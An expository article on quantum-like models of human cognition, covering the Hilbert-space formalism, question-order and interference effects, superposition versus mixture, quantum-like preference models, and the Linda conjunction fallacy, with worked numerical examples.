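# Quantum-like models of belief, preference and intention, and what they commit a theory to

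## Classical and quantum-like probability as models of a mind

Quantum-like models of cognition are mathematical models of human judgement and choice that take their probability rules from quantum theory. They represent a person's state of mind as a state vector, an arrow of fixed length in an abstract space, and the possible answers to a question as directions in that space, or bundles of directions. The closer the arrow lies to an answer, the more probable that answer is, and once the person has given it, the arrow points that way. Psychologists mostly call the field quantum cognition. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025) reviews models of probability judgement, similarity, causal inference, memory and perception, among other things.

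Interest in quantum-like models comes from experiments in which people's answers break the rules of classical probability. People may rate a description as more probable when it includes an extra detail, or answer a pollster's questions differently when their order changes. Psychologists often explain each kind of result with its own mental shortcut. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, present quantum-like models as a middle way, less restrictive than classical probability but still bound by one set of axioms.

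Quantum-like models do not depend on any hypothesis about quantum physics in the brain. Such hypotheses remain hotly contested, and Busemeyer and Bruza call themselves agnostic about them in the field's textbook, *Quantum Models of Cognition and Decision*.

### Origins of the programme

The idea of applying quantum concepts to the mind is nearly as old as quantum theory. Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, introduced complementarity in a 1927 lecture. Two ways of measuring something are complementary when nobody can carry out both at once but a full account needs both. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, trace Bohr's wish to extend the concept to the mind. He closed the lecture with an analogy to the way human ideas form, and two years later he wrote that the need for such descriptions was "perhaps most familiar to us from psychological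 problems". William James had used the word in 1890 for parts of a split consciousness that ignore each other, and historians still argue over whether Bohr got it from him. Bohr never turned his idea about the mind into a formal model.

That did not happen until the 1990s, when several people started on it independently. Diederik Aerts, a physicist in Brussels, and his student Sven Aerts argued that probabilities outside the classical axioms can describe human decisions. Their paper appeared in the first issue of *Foundations of Science* in 1995 (some reference lists have 1994). Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo recall the hope that a new journal's reviewers would be more open than usual in their history of the Brussels group, *From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation I* (2024). They also recall an example from those years. A child says that she is not hungry. Asked whether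 she would like some chocolate, she says yes. Asked again whether she is hungry, she says yes to that too. The question about chocolate has changed the state that the question about hunger was meant to reveal.

Bordley (1998) came to the subject from decision analysis at General Motors. Splitting an uncertain event into sub-events should not change its total probability, but in *Quantum Mechanical and Human Violations of Compound Probability Principles* he argued that quantum physics and human judgement both violate this principle in very similar ways. In *Classical and quantum mechanics on information spaces*, Khrennikov (1999) built a mechanics of ideas on p-adic numbers. In this number system, two strings of digits are close when they begin alike, so he could use closeness to represent mental association. The models that psychologists now fit to data use more standard mathematics.

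A community formed only after a workshop at Stanford in 2007. The *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* published a special issue on the subject in 2009, and Bruza, Busemeyer and Gabora (2009) described several of its papers as speculative in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Quantum Cognition*. In their 2022 review, Pothos and Busemeyer say that researchers began applying these ideas more widely to experimental data with that issue. Busemeyer and Bruza published their textbook in 2012 and rewrote all its chapters for a second edition in 2025.

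### The classical picture

*Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2013) introduces the two kinds of probability with a hypothetical person and two yes-no questions, whether she is employed and whether she is happy. Most people know whether they have a job, so here the first question will instead be whether her job is secure.

Classical probability theory, as Andrei Kolmogorov formulated it in 1933, starts from a set of possibilities. Each possibility is one complete way things could be, so it settles both questions and any others. The answer "secure" is the subset of possibilities in which her job is secure, and "happy" is another subset. A probability function assigns every subset a number from 0 to 1 and assigns the whole set 1. If subsets do not overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities.

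Two rules follow at once. "Secure and happy" is the overlap of two subsets, and an overlap has no first and second member, so

Pr(secure and happy) = Pr(happy and secure).

And since her job is either secure or not, those two subsets cut "happy" into two pieces with nothing left over:

Pr(happy) = Pr(secure and happy) + Pr(not secure and happy).

The second rule is the law of total probability. If "secure and happy" has probability 0.5 and "not secure and happy" has 0.1, then "happy" has 0.6. The law also implies that Pr(happy) lies between the probability of being happy given a secure job and the probability of being happy given an insecure one, because it is a weighted average of the two.

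In the classical model, the person is already in one of the possibilities, and the interviewer finds out something about which. Predicting answers in an interview takes a further assumption, that asking the first question changes nothing, and Kolmogorov's axioms do not include it. "Says she is happy when that question comes first" and "says she is happy after the question about her job" can be two different events, in which case the axioms do not require their probabilities to be equal. Pothos and Busemeyer grant the same for dates: "employed on Monday and happy on Tuesday" need not be as probable as "happy on Monday and employed on Tuesday". So when people's answers depend on the order of the questions, that is evidence against the assumption that asking changes nothing, but not by itself against classical probability.

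### The quantum-like picture

A quantum-like model replaces the set of possibilities with a Hilbert space, which is a vector space where vectors have lengths and angles between them. (The full definition also requires completeness, but every finite-dimensional space of this kind is complete, and nearly all the psychological models use finite-dimensional spaces.) A simple example is a sheet of paper with one point marked as the origin. Each answer is now represented by a subspace instead of a subset, such as a line or plane through the origin, or something with more dimensions. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology*, suggest that replacing sets with spaces may be the most important assumption in quantum-like modelling.

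A state vector, an arrow ψ of length 1, represents the person's state of mind. "Yes" and "no" to the same question lie at right angles, because a person who is certain of "yes" must have no chance of saying "no". Usually ψ points along neither and is a weighted sum of the two, called a superposition. The weights are called amplitudes. A superposition differs from a definite answer that nobody knows.

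To get a probability out of this, drop a perpendicular from the tip of ψ onto the subspace of the answer. The operation that does so is the answer's projector, in practice a matrix, and doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The probability of the answer is the squared length of the resulting shadow. This is the Born rule, after the physicist Max Born. If S is the projector for "secure", then

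Pr(secure) = ‖Sψ‖²,

where the double bars stand for length. The squaring may look arbitrary, but Pythagoras's theorem is behind it. The shadows of ψ on "yes" and on "no" are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is ψ itself, so their squares add up to 1, as probabilities should. A theorem that Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 goes a good deal further. In a space of three or more dimensions, any sensible assignment of probabilities to subspaces comes from this rule, applied to a state vector or to a mixture of several.

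Answering changes the state. After the person says "secure", her new state vector is the shadow that ψ cast on "secure", stretched back to length 1. Physicists call this update Lüders' rule. If the interviewer repeats the question straight away, she gives the same answer with certainty, since the vector now lies inside the subspace. If the interviewer moves on to happiness, the Born rule applies to the new vector and not to the old one. Multiply the two steps together and the stretching cancels out, which leaves

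Pr(secure, then happy) = ‖HSψ‖²,

with H as the projector for "happy". The order of operations runs from right to left: first S, then H. For the opposite order of questions the expression is ‖SHψ‖².

If HS and SH are the same operation, the projectors commute and the two questions are compatible. Their order then makes no difference, and the classical rules apply again. If the projectors do not commute, the questions are incompatible, and the two orders can give different probabilities.

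### An example with angles

A two-dimensional example is enough to show this. "Secure" is a horizontal line, at 0°, and "not secure" is a vertical one, at 90°. "Happy" is at 30°, close to "secure" because the two tend to go together, which puts "not happy" at 120°. The state vector is a unit arrow pointing at −30°. The example requires only that the shadow of a unit arrow on a line has a length equal to the cosine of the angle between them, and that the squared cosines of 30° and 60° are 3/4 and 1/4.

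Ask about happiness first. The state vector is 60° away from "happy", so she says "happy" with probability 1/4. Now start again and ask about her job first. The state vector is 30° away from "secure", so she says "secure" with probability 3/4, and the vector swings up to 0°. From there "happy" is only 30° away, so she goes on to say "happy" with probability 3/4. The two answers together have probability 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16. The same procedure fills in the rest:

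| Pair of answers | Job question first | Happiness question first |
|---|---|---|
| secure, happy | 9/16 | 3/16 |
| secure, not happy | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| not secure, happy | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| not secure, not happy | 3/16 | 9/16 |

Each column adds up to 1, so each order taken alone is a valid classical distribution. The classical rules fail when the two orders are compared. "Secure and happy" is three times as probable in one order as in the other. The law of total probability also fails. When the job question comes first, the probabilities of the two ways of ending up at "happy" add up to 10/16, but a person who has heard only the happiness question says "happy" with probability 4/16. The direct probability minus the sum, −6/16, is the interference term. "Secure, then happy" is also more probable, at 9/16, than "happy" on its own, at 4/16, whereas in classical probability a conjunction can't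 be more probable than either of its parts.

The drawing makes this result unsurprising. "Secure" lies between the state vector and "happy", so projecting onto "secure" first brings the state closer to "happy". Pothos and Busemeyer suggest a psychological reading of a similar figure, in which concluding that she has a job makes the person feel good about herself and therefore readier to say that she is happy. The angles here were chosen for easy arithmetic, and they produce a very large effect. It shrinks as the angle between the two pairs of axes decreases, and disappears at 0°.

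The geometry also shows which classical step fails. The law of total probability needs "happy" to split into a part that overlaps with "secure" and a part that overlaps with "not secure", but the line for "happy" has no such parts because it meets each of the other two lines only at the origin. Bruza and colleagues make the same point in terms of logic, noting that subspaces obey all the laws that subsets obey except the distributive law, which the proof of the law of total probability requires. For the same geometric reason, no state vector can make the person certain about both questions. If she is sure that her job is secure, her vector lies at 0°, and she still has a one in four chance of saying that she is unhappy.

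### When the questions are compatible

A modeller who believes that people can hold both questions in mind at once needs a bigger space with four axes, one for each combination of answers, such as "secure and happy" or "secure and unhappy". "Secure" is a plane spanned by two of the axes, and "happy" is another plane that shares one of them. The shared axis represents "secure and happy", which the flat drawing could not represent. The projectors commute, and every probability obeys the classical rules.

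Each additional compatible yes-no question doubles the number of dimensions the space needs, so ten require 1,024. Wang and Busemeyer conjecture that a mind uses a space this large only for combinations of questions it has met often, and otherwise uses a smaller one and takes the questions one at a time. If so, the same two questions could be incompatible for a novice and compatible for an expert, which has no counterpart in physics.

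The mathematics does not determine which case applies. The psychologist has to choose when building the model, and also has to choose the angles and the starting vector, much as a Bayesian has to choose prior probabilities. Busemeyer and colleagues describe making these choices for a task in which people sorted faces into two categories and then decided how to act towards them. They began with a two-dimensional model because it was simplest, but it did not match the data. A four-dimensional model did. The questions were still incompatible in four dimensions, because the model used one set of axes for the category and a rotated set for the action, so the projectors again did not commute.

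### Complex numbers and phases

The worked example used real numbers, but quantum theory allows complex amplitudes, and many quantum-like models use them. The case of the person who hears only the question about happiness helps show what difference this makes. Her amplitude for "happy" is the sum of two pieces, one through "secure" and one through "not secure". The first is 3/4. The second is −1/4, with a minus sign because the state vector points below the horizontal. Their sum is 1/2, which squares to the probability of 1/4 found earlier. If the second piece had been +1/4, the sum would have been 1, and she would have been certain to say "happy".

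So the sign matters a great deal, and with real numbers there are only two signs. A complex number has something finer. *Quantum Interference and Superposition in Cognition* (2007) introduces it to readers without the mathematics as a magnitude r together with a phase φ, in the notation re^(iφ). It helps to think of a small arrow of length r that points in the direction φ. A plus sign is a phase of 0° and a minus sign is a phase of 180°; complex numbers supply all the angles in between. If φ is the angle between the two pieces in the example, the probability of "happy" becomes

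10/16 + (6/16) cos φ.

At 180° this gives the 4/16 shown in the drawing. At 90° it gives 10/16, the classical total, and at 0° it gives 1. Only the difference between the phases affects the result, since rotating every amplitude by the same angle leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Psychologists sometimes object to describing a state of mind with imaginary numbers. Busemeyer and colleagues reply that electrical engineers and researchers on human perception already use complex numbers in Fourier analysis, the standard method for breaking a signal into waves, and that the resulting probabilities are always real. That answers the objection, but a more serious one is that nobody can observe a phase directly. *Quantum Cognitive Triad. Semantic geometry of context representation* (2020) calls this the phase problem and argues that because of it, many models only fit results after the fact. Physicists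 know what phases mean for electron spins and the polarisation of light, and can reconstruct them by experiment. A psychologist who knew the size of both pieces in the example, but had no independent way to determine the phase, could fit any probability of "happy" from 1/4 to 1 by choosing the phase to match.

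## Superposition in beliefs, preferences and intentions

Someone with an even chance of telling an interviewer that her job is secure may already hold a view that the interviewer doesn't know, or she may have no view yet. As Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Potential of Using Quantum Theory to Build Models of Cognition*, traditional psychological models assume that she already holds a view. Quantum-like models can also represent a person who has no view yet, by using a superposition.

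For a yes-no question, a superposition is any state vector of the form

ψ = a·(yes) + b·(no),

where neither amplitude is zero. Before the question, the model gives the two answers the probabilities |a|² and |b|² and does not assign the person either of them. A state is a superposition only relative to some question. A vector halfway between the two answers about her job lies exactly on the axis of an answer to some other question, and about that one she is certain.

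A mixture is a list of states with an ordinary probability for each. Suppose half of a firm's employees are convinced their jobs are secure and the other half are convinced their jobs are not secure. An interviewer who meets one of them and knows nothing else about her can describe her with a 50/50 mixture.

### Telling the two apart

As before, "secure" is at 0° and "not secure" is at 90°. The equal superposition is an arrow at 45°, so the probability of "secure" is the squared cosine of 45°, which is 0.5. The 50/50 mixture of an arrow at 0° and an arrow at 90° also gives 0.5. Asking only this question could not distinguish the superposition from the mixture, however many interviews were held. Lambert Mogiliansky, Zamir and Zwirn (2018), in *Type Indeterminacy*, make the same point about choices. When there is only one decision to predict, a state vector gives the same predictions as an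 ordinary list of probabilities.

If we add a question about whether she is ready to take out a mortgage and put "ready" at 45°, the superposition lies on that axis, so she says "ready" with probability 1. In the mixture, she is at either 0° or 90°. Both are 45° from "ready", so she says "ready" with probability 0.5 in either case.

Testing for a superposition requires asking the person about her job first, because someone with a settled view about mortgages would also always answer "ready". The job question moves a superposed person to 0° or 90°, which lowers her probability of saying "ready" from 1 to 0.5. For the mixture, the probability stays at 0.5 because she was already at 0° or 90°.

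### The density matrix

Modellers often want to handle both kinds of state with one formula, and the density matrix lets them. For a state vector with real amplitudes a and b, it is a square of four numbers, with a² and b² on the diagonal and the product ab in the other two places. For a mixture, the modeller works out the matrix of each state on the list and averages them, weighted by their probabilities. The two states above come out like this:

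| | Equal superposition | 50/50 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "secure" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Row for "not secure" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |

The diagonals agree and the off-diagonal entries do not. To get the probability of an answer, Busemeyer and colleagues multiply the density matrix ρ by the answer's projector P and add up the diagonal of the product. This sum is the trace, so the rule is

Pr(answer) = tr(Pρ).

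For "secure", the rule gives the top-left entry of ρ, so the off-diagonal entries don't affect the result. The projector for "ready" has 0.5 in all four places. If the diagonal entries of ρ are both 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries are both c, the rule gives 0.5 + c. This is 1 for the superposition and 0.5 for the mixture, and the difference comes entirely from the off-diagonal entries.

But they depend on the choice of axes. In the axes of the mortgage question, the superposition's matrix has a 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. A test that works in any axes is to multiply the matrix by itself and take the trace. *Preparation and Measurement in Quantum Memory Models* (2018) explains that the result is 1 for a single state vector, which physicists call a pure state, and less than 1 for a mixture. The mixture here gives 0.5.

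Busemeyer and colleagues mention the complication that the same density matrix can come from infinitely many different lists of vectors. Suppose half the people in a group have a vector at 45° and the other half have one at −45°. Each person is in an equal superposition about her job, but the off-diagonal entries are 0.5 for one half and −0.5 for the other. These average to zero, so the group has the same matrix as an evenly split group in which everybody has made up her mind. In this model, no question a pollster could ask would distinguish the two groups if each person answers only once. Busemeyer and colleagues do not regard this as necessarily a defect, since it makes the density matrix a more general way to represent uncertainty. But a density matrix that looks like a mixture of settled views is not evidence that anyone's view is settled.

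### Beliefs

A belief is the simplest thing to represent with the vector, with each axis standing for one answer to a factual question. *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2015) describes a judge who must consider whether a defendant is guilty and whether to punish him. In the model, the judge can decide on punishment while still in a superposition of "guilty" and "not guilty".

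Superposition differs from ordinary doubt. A Bayesian can describe an unsure judge by giving her a degree of belief of 0.5 in the defendant's guilt. That degree of belief is a definite state, and she is uncertain about the defendant, not about her own opinion. A judge in superposition has no answer to the question of guilt before she is asked.

Belief vectors also raise a question about what the probabilities measure. In a well-known experiment, participants read about Linda, a woman who sounds like a feminist, and judge how likely it is that she is a bank teller. Busemeyer and Wang represent the belief as a vector close to the "not a bank teller" axis, so that the squared length of its projection onto the "bank teller" axis is 0.02. They interpret this number as the probability of saying "yes", but the participants were judging likelihood, not answering yes or no. A model of their judgements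 therefore needs the further assumption that the likelihood people report equals the probability that they would say "yes" if asked.

### Preferences

The standard economic model of uncertainty about another person's preferences comes from John Harsanyi. Each player in a game has a type, a complete description of her tastes, beliefs and private information. She knows her own type and the others don't, so all the uncertainty comes from their lack of information. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues replace the type with a state vector. Their agent is in a superposition of types, and an act of choice makes one of them actual.

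They illustrate this with workers in a dangerous industry, who often neglect safety rules although they seemed sensibly cautious before they took the job. In the first scenario the employer imposes a dangerous task, and the workers decide only whether to use safety equipment. All of them are willing to, so the state vector lies on the "use" axis. In the second scenario the workers first choose between the dangerous job and a safe one. The axis for the dangerous job is 60° away from "use", and the axis for the safe job is 30° away on the other side. One worker in four therefore takes the dangerous job, and a worker who has done so uses the equipment with probability 0.25. The other three in four stay in the safe job, and when a questionnaire asks what they would do in the dangerous one, they choose the equipment with probability 0.75. Over the whole group this gives

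0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625,

compared with 1 in the first scenario. Since the total includes the workers who declined the dangerous job, the drop can't come just from reckless people selecting themselves into it.

These numbers are invented, so they show only that the model can produce the pattern. The proposed explanation is that people use an abstract sense of risk when choosing a job and an emotional one when choosing equipment, and cannot adopt both at once. An ordinary model in which taking a dangerous job makes people play down the danger would also predict a drop.

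La Mura (2008), in *Projective Expected Utility*, uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. His vector represents a lottery, and its amplitudes are the square roots of the probabilities of the prizes. A symmetric matrix U represents the preference, and the value of a lottery x is x′Ux, the product of U with the vector on both sides. If only the diagonal entries of U are nonzero, this is ordinary expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A nonzero off-diagonal entry adds a premium or a discount for a lottery that combines two outcomes.

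This is enough to reproduce the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, because the second pair of lotteries is the first with the chances of winning multiplied by four. La Mura assigns a utility of 13 to $4,000, 10 to $3,000 and 0 to no prize, and sets the off-diagonal entries that combine winning with getting nothing to −1. The 20% chance is then worth 2.6 − 0.8 = 1.8 and the 25% chance about 1.63. The sure $3,000 is worth the full 10, because it has only one possible outcome and nothing is subtracted, while the 80% chance is worth 10.4 − 0.8 = 9.6.

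La Mura uses a mixture to model a puzzle of Daniel Ellsberg's. A box holds 300 balls: 100 are red, and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, and would also rather bet against red than against green. For simplicity, he assumes that the other 200 balls are either all green or all blue, with equal probability. A bet on red and a bet on green then both win with probability 1/3. But the red bet is one lottery with known odds, while the green bet is a mixture of two lotteries, one of which can't win. The density matrices of the two bets have the same diagonal, but the off-diagonal entry is about 0.47 for red and 0.24 for green. If U gives a premium of 0.1 to combining winning and losing, the red bet is worth about 0.43 and the green bet 0.38. Betting against red is worth about 0.76, and against green 0.71.

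A quantum-like model of preference need not contain a superposed preference. Nobody in La Mura's theory has an indefinite preference, because his axioms require the decision-maker to rank all lotteries completely and consistently. He also notes that the uncertainty in the world may be entirely classical. Basieva, Khrennikova and colleagues (2018) represent the agent's beliefs by pure states in their model of choice between lotteries, but they take the utility functions from classical decision theory.

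### Intentions

What a person is going to do often depends on what she expects others to do, and a model of intention can represent both in one space. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The joint space for one player has four axes, one for each combination of the move she expects and the move she makes. Before the game, her vector can be a superposition of all four, with no definite expectation and no definite plan. If she is told that the other player has defected, the vector moves to the plane spanned by the two axes for expected defection, but she can remain superposed about her own move. Busemeyer and colleagues use a space of this form for their task with faces, with the category of a face in place of the expected move. They treat being told the category as having the same effect on the vector as judging it oneself.

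Khrennikova, Khrennikov and Haven (2012), in *The quantum-like description of the dynamics of party governance*, similarly model American voters, who choose a party for Congress and a party for president. The four axes are the four possible combinations, including the two split tickets. If nothing outside acts on the voter, her preferences fluctuate forever under the equations, which the researchers take to describe people with no firm allegiance. To make her settle on a vote, the researchers add the influence of the mass media and her social surroundings.

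In ordinary language, intending something involves settling on it, so a voter who may still vote any of four ways has not formed an intention. The vector represents her tendencies to choose. In the mathematics, only the labels on the axes distinguish these tendencies from preferences.

### Other ways of being unsettled

Indefinite preferences in this sense are easy to confuse with several other kinds that economists and philosophers discuss.

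An incomplete preference leaves some options unranked. For example, a graduate may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even after the law firm offers slightly more money. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer law. Incompleteness alone does not determine how likely she is to choose law, whereas a superposition always does. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues describe an agent with both, who can rank any three of four items but not all four. The agent may choose a from {a, b, c}, then b from {b, c, d}, and then c from {a, c}, because the second choice changed the ranking revealed by the first.

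Vagueness concerns the boundaries of a description. If a tenant wants a flat near her office, there may be no fact about whether a twenty-five-minute walk counts as near. "Near" is vague even if she knows exactly which flats she would take and in what order. Busemeyer and Wang list vagueness among the subjects to which researchers have applied quantum-like models, so a superposition may be one way to model it. But an indefinite preference isn't necessarily a vague one.

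A diner who wants fish on some evenings and meat on others may have a preference that varies at random but is definite each time. Economists represent such people with random utility models. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues point out that these models do not require a person to repeat her choice if the experimenter immediately offers it again, while their own model does. In practice that test is weak, because a diner whose taste changes only from one evening to the next will also repeat her choice within a minute.

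Finally, people may construct a preference as they express it. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues recall an experiment by the psychologist Leon Festinger, whose participants sorted spools and gave square pegs a quarter turn, and agreed that this was very boring. Festinger then offered them a dollar to recommend the task to the next participant. Those who accepted later said it was enjoyable. Wang and colleagues think superposition naturally fits the view that people construct their judgements when asked. But "constructed" only describes how a preference forms, and leaves open whether the person already had a definite one. Festinger's participants seem to have had a definite opinion of the task and then changed it.

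### Whose state the vector describes

So far, the vector has represented the state of one person. But most experiments collect a single answer or a single pair of answers from each participant and pool the results. In *Quantum cognition goes beyond-quantum*, Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018) ask which participant's beliefs the vector is supposed to represent.

A physicist can use one apparatus to measure thousands of particles in the same state, but a psychologist has hundreds of people and tests most of them only once. To interpret the pooled frequencies as each individual's probabilities, the psychologist has to assume that all participants have the same initial state vector, choose in the same way, and enter the same new state after giving the same answer. According to *Preparation and Measurement in Quantum Memory Models*, it is "highly unlikely" that even two people share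 an initial state.

On the population reading, the state describes the group and predicts what share of it will give each answer. Evidence for this is relatively easy to get. A pollster needs large samples and must assign people at random to the different questions or question orders, so that each sample represents the same population. But we can learn little about individuals from these shares. If 30% of a group smoke, a randomly chosen member will answer "yes" to "Do you smoke?" with probability 0.3, although every member already knows her answer. Aerts and colleagues contrast this with a question about nuclear energy, on which some people plausibly have no opinion until asked.

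Aerts and colleagues also explain why the Born rule could fit pooled answers even if no individual obeys it. They picture a choice between two answers as an elastic band stretched between two points, with a particle stuck somewhere along it. The band breaks at an unpredictable place, and the piece holding the particle pulls it to one end. If the band is equally likely to break anywhere, the probabilities follow the Born rule. Where the band is likely to break may differ from person to person, but averaging over all possible ways of breaking gives the Born rule again.

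This works only for single questions. With two questions in a row, the pooled result is an average of products, which generally differs from the product of the averages. Suppose that half the participants say "yes" to each question with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. The average probability of "yes" is 0.5 for each question, so the product of the averages is 0.25, but the share who say "yes" twice is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. Aerts and colleagues conclude that describing a group of differing individuals will generally require probability rules more general than those of quantum theory.

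Pooled data can still rule out the possibility that every participant had a definite view that the question about jobs left unchanged. They do so if asking that question first changes the share who say they are ready for a mortgage. If the share stays the same, participants may still be in superpositions whose effects on the share cancel out, as in the group with vectors at 45° and −45°.

The individual reading requires many answers from the same person, each given from the same starting state. Busemeyer and colleagues partly met this requirement in the faces task by collecting at least 34 answers per condition from each of 246 participants, but the probabilities they report are averages over the participants. They also acknowledge that something has to return the person to a neutral state between trials and that little is known about how this happens. If the person doesn't return to that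 state, their 34 answers come from slightly different states, and pooling them raises the same problem as pooling answers from different people.

Haven and Khrennikov (2016), in *Statistical and subjective interpretations of probability in quantum-like models of cognition*, trace the difficulty to quantum physics, where the meaning of the state is also in dispute. Aerts and colleagues avoid part of it by assigning the state to the situation or concept that all the participants consider, rather than to a person or a group. Each participant then acts as a measuring instrument, and the initial state is the same for everyone by definition. The participants may still differ in how they choose, so the problem with sequences of questions remains.

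### Decisions without a collapse

Many presentations of these models describe an answer as the collapse of a "mental wave function", in which the state vector suddenly jumps to one of the axes. In *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making*, Asano, Basieva and Khrennikov (2026) want to drop the phrase because they consider it a source of mystification in both physics and psychology.

They replace the jump with a gradual process called decoherence. The density matrix changes over time under the Gorini–Kossakowski–Sudarshan–Lindblad equation, which physicists use for systems in contact with their surroundings. One part of the equation represents the person's internal tendencies, and another represents the influence of her environment, such as incoming information and social pressure. A decision is a steady state, in which the density matrix no longer changes.

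In the simplest case the influence of the environment shrinks the off-diagonal entries at a constant rate Γ. If nothing favours either answer about her job, the employee who began in the equal superposition has a probability of saying "ready" of

0.5 + 0.5e^(−Γt)

after a time t. It starts at 1, falls to 0.68 when Γt is 1 and to 0.52 when Γt is 3, and approaches the 0.5 of the mixture. If the environment also pushes her towards options with higher utility, the steady state can reproduce a formula that economists already use, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its utility. The off-diagonal entries do not always vanish. Asano and colleagues prove that some of them survive when the person's internal tendencies couple two options with unequal probabilities, and they interpret this as deliberation that never quite ends.

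Under the equation, a decision takes time rather than happening in a sudden jump, and researchers could compare that time with how long people take to decide. The equation does not explain why a particular person gives one answer rather than the other. When the off-diagonal entries are gone, the diagonal entries are still 0.5 and 0.5, but the employee says either "secure" or "not secure". Asano and colleagues still use the usual projection formula for the state that follows a particular answer, and call the change a "semantic reduction".

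## Interference and probabilities that do not add up

If a person has not yet answered one question, a quantum-like model can give her answer to another question a probability that differs from the sum of the probabilities of reaching it through each possible answer to the first. In the example with the secure job, the difference was −6/16. This difference comes from the squaring in the Born rule, which also limits how large it can be.

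### Squaring a sum

Take two yes-no questions, A and B. The state vector is the sum of its shadow on "yes to A" and its shadow on "no to A". Projecting both shadows onto "yes to B" gives two amplitudes, x and y, one for each route to that answer. Someone who answers A first follows one route or the other, so the total probability of reaching "yes to B" is |x|² + |y|². For someone who hears only B, the model adds the amplitudes before squaring:

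|x + y|² = |x|² + |y|² + 2|x||y| cos φ.

The angle φ is the difference between the phases of x and y. The last term, called the interference term, is positive when φ is below 90°, negative when φ is between 90° and 180°, and zero when φ is 90° or one route has no amplitude. If "yes to B" is a plane or something larger, x and y are vectors and φ depends on their directions, but the formula has the same form. For compatible questions the two vectors are always perpendicular, so the interference term is zero and the law of total probability holds.

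The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the interference term is at most 2|x||y|, twice the square root of the product of the two route probabilities. The term is therefore small when either route is almost impossible. The interference terms for "yes to B" and "no to B" add up to zero, because the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1 whether or not A comes first.

Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, warn that "interference" has two meanings. Psychologists also say that question A interferes with question B when answering A changes the share of people who say yes to B. This effect is a pattern in data, and some classical models produce it too.

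### Linda

Participants read a story about Linda, who studied philosophy and was active in an anti-nuclear movement. Many of them rated "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This is a mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People make the same mistake when they bet, so a misunderstanding of the word "probability" does not explain it. In one experiment, participants preferred betting that a cigarette tax would rise and teenage smoking would fall to betting only that teenage smoking would fall.

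Tull and Ozawa describe a two-dimensional model of the problem, which they take from Busemeyer and Bruza's textbook. In degrees, "feminist" is at 0°, "bank teller" is at 72° and the state vector is at −9°, close to "feminist". The amplitude for "bank teller" has two parts:

- through "feminist": cos 9° × cos 72° = 0.305
- through "not feminist": −sin 9° × sin 72° = −0.149

They add up to 0.156, and the square of that is 0.024. Squared separately, they give 0.093 and 0.022. The interference term is 2 × 0.305 × (−0.149), or −0.091, so

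Pr(bank teller) = 0.093 + 0.022 − 0.091 = 0.024.

"Feminist, then bank teller" has a probability of 0.093, almost four times that of "bank teller" alone. The conjunction fallacy appears whenever the interference term is negative and larger in magnitude than the probability of "not feminist, then bank teller", which is 0.022 here.

These probabilities are calculated from the chosen angles, not taken from people's ratings. In an early draft of *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues (2018) suggest choosing the angle between the two axes by imagining that Linda is certainly a feminist and asking how likely she would then be to work as a bank teller.

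Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, use a much larger space. Its axes stand for combinations of features, such as feminism with age or profession with salary, and each answer covers many axes. In their psychological interpretation, the details of the story make it hard to imagine Linda working in a bank. Once people have accepted that she is a feminist, they think about feminists in general, some of whom work in banks.

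They quote average ratings that Morier and Borgida collected in 1984: 0.83 for "feminist", 0.26 for "bank teller" and 0.36 for both. The two-dimensional model can reproduce all three if it has a complex phase of about 122°. That is no test, because the model has three adjustable quantities. But Morier and Borgida also asked about "feminist or bank teller", which got 0.60. This is a second fallacy, since "feminist or bank teller" can't be less probable than "feminist". The model treats the "or" statement as the denial of "not a bank teller, then not a feminist". With the values that fit the other three ratings, it gives

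1 − 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.68.

So it correctly puts the rating below 0.83, but misses the actual figure by 0.08.

### Why the likelier event comes first

The calculation for Linda started with "feminist". In the other order, the conjunction has a probability of only 0.024 × 0.095, or about 0.002, and there is no fallacy. The explanation therefore needs a rule about order, which quantum theory does not supply. Busemeyer and colleagues assume that people consider the more likely event first, unless one event would naturally cause the other, in which case they start with the cause. They suggest that the more likely event comes to mind sooner because it matches the story better. People may also prefer to start with a question they expect to answer with yes.

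This rule makes the model easier to refute. With "feminist" first,

Pr(feminist, then bank teller) = Pr(feminist) × Pr(bank teller after feminist).

The last factor is at most 1, so the conjunction can't be more probable than "feminist". People should therefore rate a conjunction above its less likely part, but never above both parts. Such ratings are rare and occur mostly when both events are very likely. Busemeyer and colleagues attribute them to random error, which some rival accounts use to explain the whole fallacy.

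The model also limits the fallacy more when the two events are about equally likely. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen found this pattern in 1991. When they paired events with average ratings of 0.77 and 0.23, the conjunction was rated 0.38, well above the less likely event. The conjunction was rated 0.67 for events rated 0.76 and 0.69, and 0.18 for events rated 0.28 and 0.19.

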